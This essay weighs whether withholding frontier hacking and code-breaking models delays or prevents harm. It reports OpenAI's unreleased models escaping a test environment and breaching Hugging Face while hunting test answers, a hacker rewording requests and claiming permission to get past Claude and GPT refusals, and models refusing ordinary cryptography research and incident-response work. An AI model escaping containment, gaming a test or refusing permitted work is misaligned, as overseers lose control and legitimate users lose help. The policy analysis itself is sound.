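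By December 2026, open-weight models had reached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits for given flaws and at breaking into small simulated networks. The best evidence for each skill comes from a different model, and no published comparison shows one open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at everything. In August, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's combined hacking index, level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

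Nobody can say whether an open-weight model had also matched it at discovering unknown flaws in large programs. In June, the best models were already close to the maximum score on every benchmark for this that Epoch AI could find. The number of flaws a company reports is a poor substitute, because it depends heavily on how much the company spends and which programs it searches.

Open-weight models caught up earlier than past trends suggested. Epoch AI's trend line implies that closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026. If open-weight models had followed four to seven months later, their weights would have appeared between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, and K3.1 Pro's came out after seven. Being far ahead of the trend in April did not give Anthropic an equally long lead over other developers.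 OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot had all come close or caught up on some tests by the start of December, the earliest date in Anthropic's June forecast.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld discoveries in cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical schemes that are meant to be impractical to break without a secret key. An ordinary hacker looks for mistakes in a program, which its maker can correct. A cryptanalyst may find a weakness in the scheme itself, which affects every program that uses it, however carefully written. Fixing it usually means replacing the scheme everywhere.

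In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. After consulting the US government on what to disclose and when, the companies did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

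According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Those standards rest on different mathematical principles, so the weaknesses must lie in something older that is still in use. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to replace their own older cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They do not say whether both laboratories found the same weaknesses.

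Outsiders cannot check the claim, but the government's behaviour makes it credible. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer, describes what happened. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Two days later the Financial Times reported that the agency had asked the laboratories to pause such research and confine it to small teams that cooperate with the agency.

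According to the joint statement, the secret findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum schemes. Anthropic had separately published attacks found by Mythos Preview. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme still under consideration in a NIST competition, and includes demonstration code.

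The HAWK attack exploits a symmetry that nobody had used before and halves the scheme's effective key size. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so halving 128 bits to 64 would reduce the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while Mythos Preview needed 60 hours and $100,000. Another attack targets AES, a cipher used throughout the internet, but only a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Neither attack breaks a scheme that people rely on today.

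### What MiniMax broke

MiniMax reported code-breaking results from two models but named the schemes for only one of them, an internal research model it calls MIM. On 20 November, MiniMax published attacks on several schemes that had entered past NIST competitions and had no previously known practical attack.

Waterfall-256 and Blender-256 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. They are insecure if someone can find a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, because a forger could then swap one for the other. MIM found collisions for Waterfall-256 in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core, and for Blender-256 in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds. Both were candidates for the SHA-3 standard, but NIST chose another design.

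LOCKER and ROLLO-I were candidates for post-quantum encryption. For LOCKER, MIM cut the memory needed for a calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of about 700 million. It then recovered the shared secret in two seconds. ROLLO-I-128 took about six seconds.

MIM also found errors in the programs that accompanied some candidates, which is closer to ordinary bug-hunting. The program for DRS, a signature scheme, had one "&" where it needed two. This let MIM forge signatures in under a second without breaking the mathematics.

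The largest set of results concerns McEliece, an encryption method based on error-correcting codes. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that MIM helped recover 94 private keys in a public challenge, 55 of which nobody had published before, and ran up to 43,400 times faster than existing programs. That speed-up removes about 15 bits of security (log₂ 43,400), so even if it carried over to a scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, an attack would still take about 2¹¹³ steps. It helps with challenge keys because many of them are only slightly too hard for older methods.

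MiniMax launched its M4 model in the same week as the American statement. Ma reports MiniMax's claim that M4 broke peer-reviewed modern schemes for which no public break had previously been reported, but does not name the schemes. This claim does not show that M4 can repeat MIM's attacks, or that either model found what Anthropic and OpenAI found.

| Company and model | What it reports breaking | Is the broken version in wide use? |
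|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, unreleased models | Unnamed cryptography that protects the internet | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | HAWK, weakened; AES with seven of ten rounds | No |
| MiniMax, MIM | Waterfall-256, Blender-256, LOCKER, ROLLO-I and others; 94 McEliece challenge keys | No |
| MiniMax, M4 | Unnamed peer-reviewed schemes | Not stated |

MiniMax does not claim to have matched the American findings. CoinLab notes that the company describes the schemes it broke as competition and research designs, not mainstream standards such as AES, RSA or SHA-256. MiniMax compares MIM with earlier models on a benchmark that researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere built. The benchmark contains 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack, plus seven harder challenges. According to MiniMax, earlier models had beaten Blender-256 only by exploiting bugs in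 the program, while MIM also broke the design.

The American companies do not mention MiniMax, but they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". On the public evidence, the American companies are well ahead, since a weakness in cryptography that protects the internet matters far more than a collision in a rejected candidate. But the gap in ability may be smaller. Experts have spent much more effort on the schemes in everyday use, but some of those may also contain a weakness that is easy to find once a model tries the right idea, and nobody outside the companies knows how hard the American discoveries were.

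### A withheld model and a withheld discovery

MiniMax published MIM's papers and attack code but withheld the model, offering access only to qualified researchers who apply by email. Anyone can check the results without access to the model by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both their models and their discoveries.

A secret discovery is harder to keep from spreading than a secret model. Someone who steals a large model still needs a cluster of chips to run it, but a mathematical weakness may fit in a short paper that a competent cryptographer could use without any AI model. The algorithm's name alone would help a rival, who could then use its best model to examine one scheme instead of dozens. The companies therefore have good reason for not naming it. But the announcement already revealed that such a weakness exists and that current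 AI can find it, which may persuade others to search.

Restrictions on the models can also hinder legitimate research. Grubbs reports that in early December Anthropic announced sweeping limits on using its models for cryptography, and that the models had refused to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks before. He fears that such rules could stifle independent research and leave the field to the NSA. Cryptographers normally come to trust a scheme after many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer outside attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Researchers could switch to downloaded models, which no laboratory can restrict, but these would be weaker than the tools the companies and the agency have.

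### Closed rivals first, open weights later

In both cases, a second closed laboratory reached a similar capability before anyone released the weights of a comparable model. OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks, but no open-weight model equalled it at building exploits for almost five months. In code-breaking, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses during the same few months. By early December, nobody had released the weights of a model known to have made a comparable discovery. Much the same happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when several organisations could train a model of its size before anyone published one.

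The order has plausible causes. The leading closed laboratories have similar amounts of computing power and work on similar problems, so they tend to develop new abilities at about the same time. Most open-weight developers have fewer chips and often offer a model on their own servers before publishing its weights.

Nobody can yet measure how long the closed laboratories' lead in code-breaking will last, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly when they made their discoveries. The lead could also end without an open-weight model catching up, if a mathematician independently finds and publishes one of the undisclosed weaknesses.

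## Whether delay prevents harm or only postpones it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted who could use it. By November, anyone could download models that matched much of its hacking ability. Critics see this as proof that withholding a model achieves nothing, while defenders say the purpose was to gain those months.

### The argument that withholding is futile

The critics' argument has four steps:

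1. Rivals will reproduce the capability.
2. At least one of them will publish the weights.
3. Nobody can withdraw published weights.
4. Withholding therefore changes only the date on which everyone has the capability, criminals included.

The claim that rivals can match a withheld capability is well supported for hacking, where other companies did so within weeks or months without access to the withheld model. One of them has always published its model so far, but it is less certain that this will continue, because only a handful of companies train open-weight models near the frontier and several have begun to limit what they release. Publication is almost certainly irreversible.

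Even if all four steps are right, withholding a capability is futile only if the harm is the same whenever the capability becomes public. For hacking, the timing plainly can matter. A model that exploits a flaw in a hospital's server can no longer use that flaw once the hospital has installed the fix. The damage therefore depends on how many systems are still exposed when the model becomes public, and people can reduce that number by installing fixes before then.

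### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that 100 systems are exposed on the day a laboratory develops a new hacking capability. Nobody will ever repair 20 of them, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or the owner has forgotten the machine exists. Owners gradually repair the other 80, and the number still waiting halves every three months. All these figures are invented. If an open-weight model with the same capability appears after d months, then:

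exposed systems = 20 + 80 × ½^(d/3)

With no delay, attackers find 100 exposed systems. After a four-month delay they find about 52, and after eight months about 33. The first four months protect about 48 systems and the next four only about 19, because owners have already made the quicker repairs.

Changing the repair rate or the floor changes the value of the same delay a great deal.

| Time to halve the repairable part | Never repaired | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 8 months |
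|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 months | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| 12 months | 20 | 83 | 70 |
| 3 months | 5 | 43 | 20 |
| 3 months | 50 | 70 | 58 |

A four-month delay is nearly enough when repairs are very fast, and a longer one adds little. If repairs are slow, most systems are still exposed even after eight months.

In the model, delay prevents some harm and only postpones the rest. Exposure is measured in system-months, one for each month a system stays exposed after publication. If repairs continue at the same pace, the 80 repairable systems accumulate 346 system-months with no delay, 137 after a four-month delay and 55 after an eight-month delay. That reduction is permanent because attackers can't use a flaw that the system's owner has already fixed. The 20 systems that nobody repairs are just as exposed whenever publication happens, so delay only postpones the harm to them.

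Closed laboratories keep developing stronger models, and each one may expose flaws in systems that seemed safe. If open-weight models always match them five months later, defenders get five months to prepare for each new capability, provided they aren't still fixing the flaws exposed by the last one.

### Delay without access to the tool

The three-month figure assumes that defenders know what to repair. If the laboratory withholds its model and tells nobody what it found, owners have only their usual methods. If those methods halve the repairable part every two years, 83 systems are still exposed after eight months instead of 33, so the delay has achieved very little.

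Giving access to a few defenders falls in between. If a quarter of the repairable systems benefit from the tool and the rest go on as before, about 71 are exposed after eight months. The result depends on which defenders the laboratory chooses, because one company that fixes a popular browser protects hundreds of millions of people who never used the model.

Defenders don't need the tool if they already know the remedy. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography are secret, but a bank can switch to the public post-quantum standards that should replace it without learning which scheme is weak or why.

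### Threats that nobody can patch

A software update cannot make a population immune to a new virus. If a model could help someone create one and nobody built any defence before its weights were released, the population would be just as exposed whether the release came this year or in five years.

Delay helps against such a threat only if people use the time to build other defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. Governments can monitor sewage for new pathogens, improve ventilation and pay for vaccine factories that can switch products quickly. These measures take years. If they halved the repairable part every three years, 94 of 100 would still be exposed after four months and 89 after eight. A lag long enough to help against hacking would therefore be nearly useless here, where it would need to be many times longer.

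Postponement alone still has some value. If publication brought a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, delaying publication by one year would lower the chance over a decade from about 18% to 17%. That benefit is small for a laboratory that had hoped to prevent the catastrophe.

### How quickly people fix what the models find

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use the time that a delay gives them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The report gives far more detail on the bugs partners found than on how many they had fixed.

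Companies that own their code seem able to fix it quickly. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Defenders can therefore do much of this work without a withheld model.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

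These counts allow a rough estimate of the repair rate. Even if every patch since May fixed a flaw that Anthropic had reported by then, the halving time for those flaws would be about eight and a half months, nearly three times as long as in the invented example. Maintainers may be fixing serious flaws faster than this, because the counts cover every severity and miss some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched.

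A shortage of people to review and fix vulnerabilities slows defenders. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links such backlogs to the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including curl's. An attacker with a similar model doesn't face this backlog, because they need only one working exploit.

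*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for the security company VulnCheck, gives reasons to discount the size of the backlog. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws already had patches before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same bugs. This helps when a maintainer finds the bug, but it also means that keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop others from discovering it.

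In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust undisclosed data. The company now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Once the full report appears, outsiders can compare it with the fingerprint to check whether Anthropic changed the report, but until then they can't judge whether the flaw is real.

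### How quickly people install the fixes

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches looks at how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that attackers were already known to be using, which ought to be the most urgent. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so organisations were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed.

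*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the underlying records, which come from the security company Qualys and count each vulnerable machine separately. Four weeks after the US government listed a flaw as exploited, 35% of cases were still open, and about 9% had no prospect of repair. If that 9% is never repaired, the number of other open cases halved roughly every 16 days. Qualys sells software for managing such repairs, so it benefits when the problem looks alarming, but its curve looks a good deal like the model's, with a fast decline and a remainder that persists.

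Installing a known fix is therefore much faster than getting one written, at least for flaws that everyone knows are urgent. Combining the two gives a rough idea of what restricting Mythos Preview achieved for open-source software. With a halving time of eight and a half months and a floor of 9 in 100, about 70 of 100 flaws would still be open when GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months later. That is a modest gain, and the figure for Firefox would be much better.

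The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that a published fix also helps attackers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs cites an estimate that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. The estimate presumably covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, but attackers who move within hours will exploit a flaw before most organisations patch it, by any of the patching times that Verizon measured.

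### What attackers have done with open-weight models

The known cases of harm from published weights are more ordinary than a wave of sophisticated attacks, which makes it harder to judge how much a delay is worth.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malware, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models are popular with these groups, but the researchers couldn't always tell which model an attacker had used. The increase may also have other causes, such as new orders from the government.

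Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study one attacker in Zhuhai, China, in unusual detail because his AI agent accidentally put his whole working directory online. He had told the agent, which ran on DeepSeek, to find targets and attack them. In one session it chose a popular automation program, sampled about 100 of the 25,209 copies it could see in China, and found three that were vulnerable. The exploit needed a web form open to anyone, but the only forms the agent found required a login. The agent's autonomous attacks compromised nothing, but the man stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers through manual attacks.

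He used DeepSeek's hosted service and had not downloaded the weights, so DeepSeek could have blocked him, as OpenAI did when it refused his requests and disabled an account it linked to him. The case is better evidence about weak safeguards on a hosted service than about open weights, although he could have moved to another host if DeepSeek had closed his account.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the attackers used open-weight models. In August the security company Dream reported that AI agents had stolen credentials from an Asian government, and a day later Taiwan said it had been the target of an AI-driven attack (Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month* (2026)). Axios described the agents as open-source, but that may refer to the software around the model rather than the model itself. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on British schools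 in which the timing of the retries suggested an AI agent. The investigators could not establish which model the attacker used or whether it ran on the attacker's own machine. Someone who runs downloaded weights leaves no records with a provider, so public reports probably undercount attacks that use them.

In the attacks whose methods are known, the intruders mostly relied on published exploits and standard Windows tools. They did not need Mythos Preview's skill at building new exploits, and the first open-weight models to match that skill had been public for only a few months by December. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a researcher who thought that criminals' skill in using AI had not caught up with their wish to use it. If so, there is a second delay, between a capability becoming public and many people being able to misuse it,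 and defenders can use that time as well.

### Whether the lag is worth protecting

UK AISI treats the delay of four to seven months it measured in July as "preparation time", but this claim applies only to defenders who have access to the most capable closed models. A small hospital without access benefits indirectly, when its suppliers release updates.

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos-class model at home by putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing systems.

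Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. The hacker was careless enough about security to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from. He used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, he reworded the request and said that he had permission. The case therefore shows that hosted safeguards failed, but it doesn't show that open weights made them irrelevant. Uren argues that an open-weight model could now do the same job. He is probably right about ordinary hacking, and withholding the best model does not prevent crimes for which a mediocre one is enough.

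His forecast about open-weight models has also held up well, except that Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs a cluster of chips rather than a home computer. But his policy advice gives a reason to value delay. He calls securing government and private systems a heavy lift, and that work takes time. Even a government that accepted everything he says about the outcome would prefer it to arrive after those systems were secured.

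The AI researcher Nathan Lambert shares Uren's doubts about restrictions but values the lag between closed and open models. In his Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Mythos was announced, he calls a lag of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing". It lets people study the most capable systems before everyone has them, and it leaves room for useful open models. He thinks the alarm was misplaced because similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had mostly not come true, and because a general ban on open models would only move their development to another country.

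Lambert also argued that running costs would limit the danger. He guessed that a model like Mythos would need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, which would keep it from "every teenager connected to the internet". This argument has held up less well, because many customers can share one cluster through a hosting company, and a successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro against a simulated company cost the British testers about $42. The lag for building exploits has also been under five months, which is shorter than the range he gave.

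Lambert acknowledged that he could be wrong. He accepted that hacking might be a red line beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey, and he asked whether open models were keeping up and whether Glasswing was improving defences. Since April, open models have nearly kept up, and Glasswing has improved defences slowly. By his own reasoning, this strengthens the case for watching models' hacking ability closely, but not for restricting open models in general.

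### Defenders left outside

Restricted access protects the people a laboratory chooses, and everyone else may be worse off than if nobody had the model. They face any attacker who obtains the capability, and they must trust a company's judgement about who deserves help. Lambert thought it untenable for the world's infrastructure to depend on one private firm. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made a commercial version of this complaint, saying the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

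An incident in July illustrates the objection. An AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and stole credentials over a weekend. To work out what the agent had done, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many containing real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the hosted models it tried first blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

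The intruders were OpenAI's own models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they had escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in other software. They were looking for answers to the test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). So a closed laboratory's unreleased model caused the harm, and a Chinese open-weight model helped to clean it up. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence (The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*).

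Wolf's conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't require publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and poor at building exploits, yet it read attack logs well. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier can fill that role. Closed laboratories could also reduce the problem by vetting incident responders in advance, though a company already under attack can't wait for approval.

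The worry about concentrated power grows with the length of the delay. During a five-month delay, a company and its partners can find flaws in other people's software that the owners can't find themselves. If withholding worked permanently, that advantage and the influence of any government able to demand access would also be permanent. People who want withholding to prevent harm, not just delay it, therefore need to say who would control the capability while it is withheld.

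### When delay could become prevention

If every developer able to match a withheld model declined to publish its equivalent, the second step of the futility argument would fail. By December, four of the five leading Chinese open-weight developers had moved in some way toward withholding such models, but each was acting alone and none had promised to withhold a capability permanently.

Restraint is fragile when it depends on several developers each choosing to withhold a capability. In a hypothetical case where five developers can match a capability and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 59% (0.9⁵). The chance that they all do so for four generations of models is 12%. If all five were Chinese, a rule from Beijing could bind them all and make their restraint much more reliable, but it would not bind a developer in Europe or America.

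Withholding a capability stops working once one company publishes it, but how soon that happens depends on how capable the company is. If the leaders all hold back and the best company that refuses is 18 months behind, defenders gain 18 months. In the original model, only about 21 systems would then be exposed, which is close to the floor. An agreement among the leaders could therefore prevent most of the avoidable harm from hacking, even if it eventually broke down. For a biological threat, the agreement would have to last far longer, because a late release would do almost as much damage as an early one.

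Such an agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. Companies that could not afford to build the model at first can then do so, and each is another possible defector.

Filtering training data could also stop the spread. Developers have less reason to abandon filtering than to abandon withholding the weights, because filtering lets them keep most of the benefits of publication. So far it has done little to reduce hacking ability in Moonshot's model, but it worked well in the small biology models of *Deep Ignorance*.

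More people could undermine a filter on training data than could break a promise not to publish. Another developer could release an equally capable model without the filter, and attackers would use that one. Someone with the right expertise but without the means to build a large model could also collect the missing material, train a filtered model on it and post the result. Once one person does this well, anyone can download the restored version.
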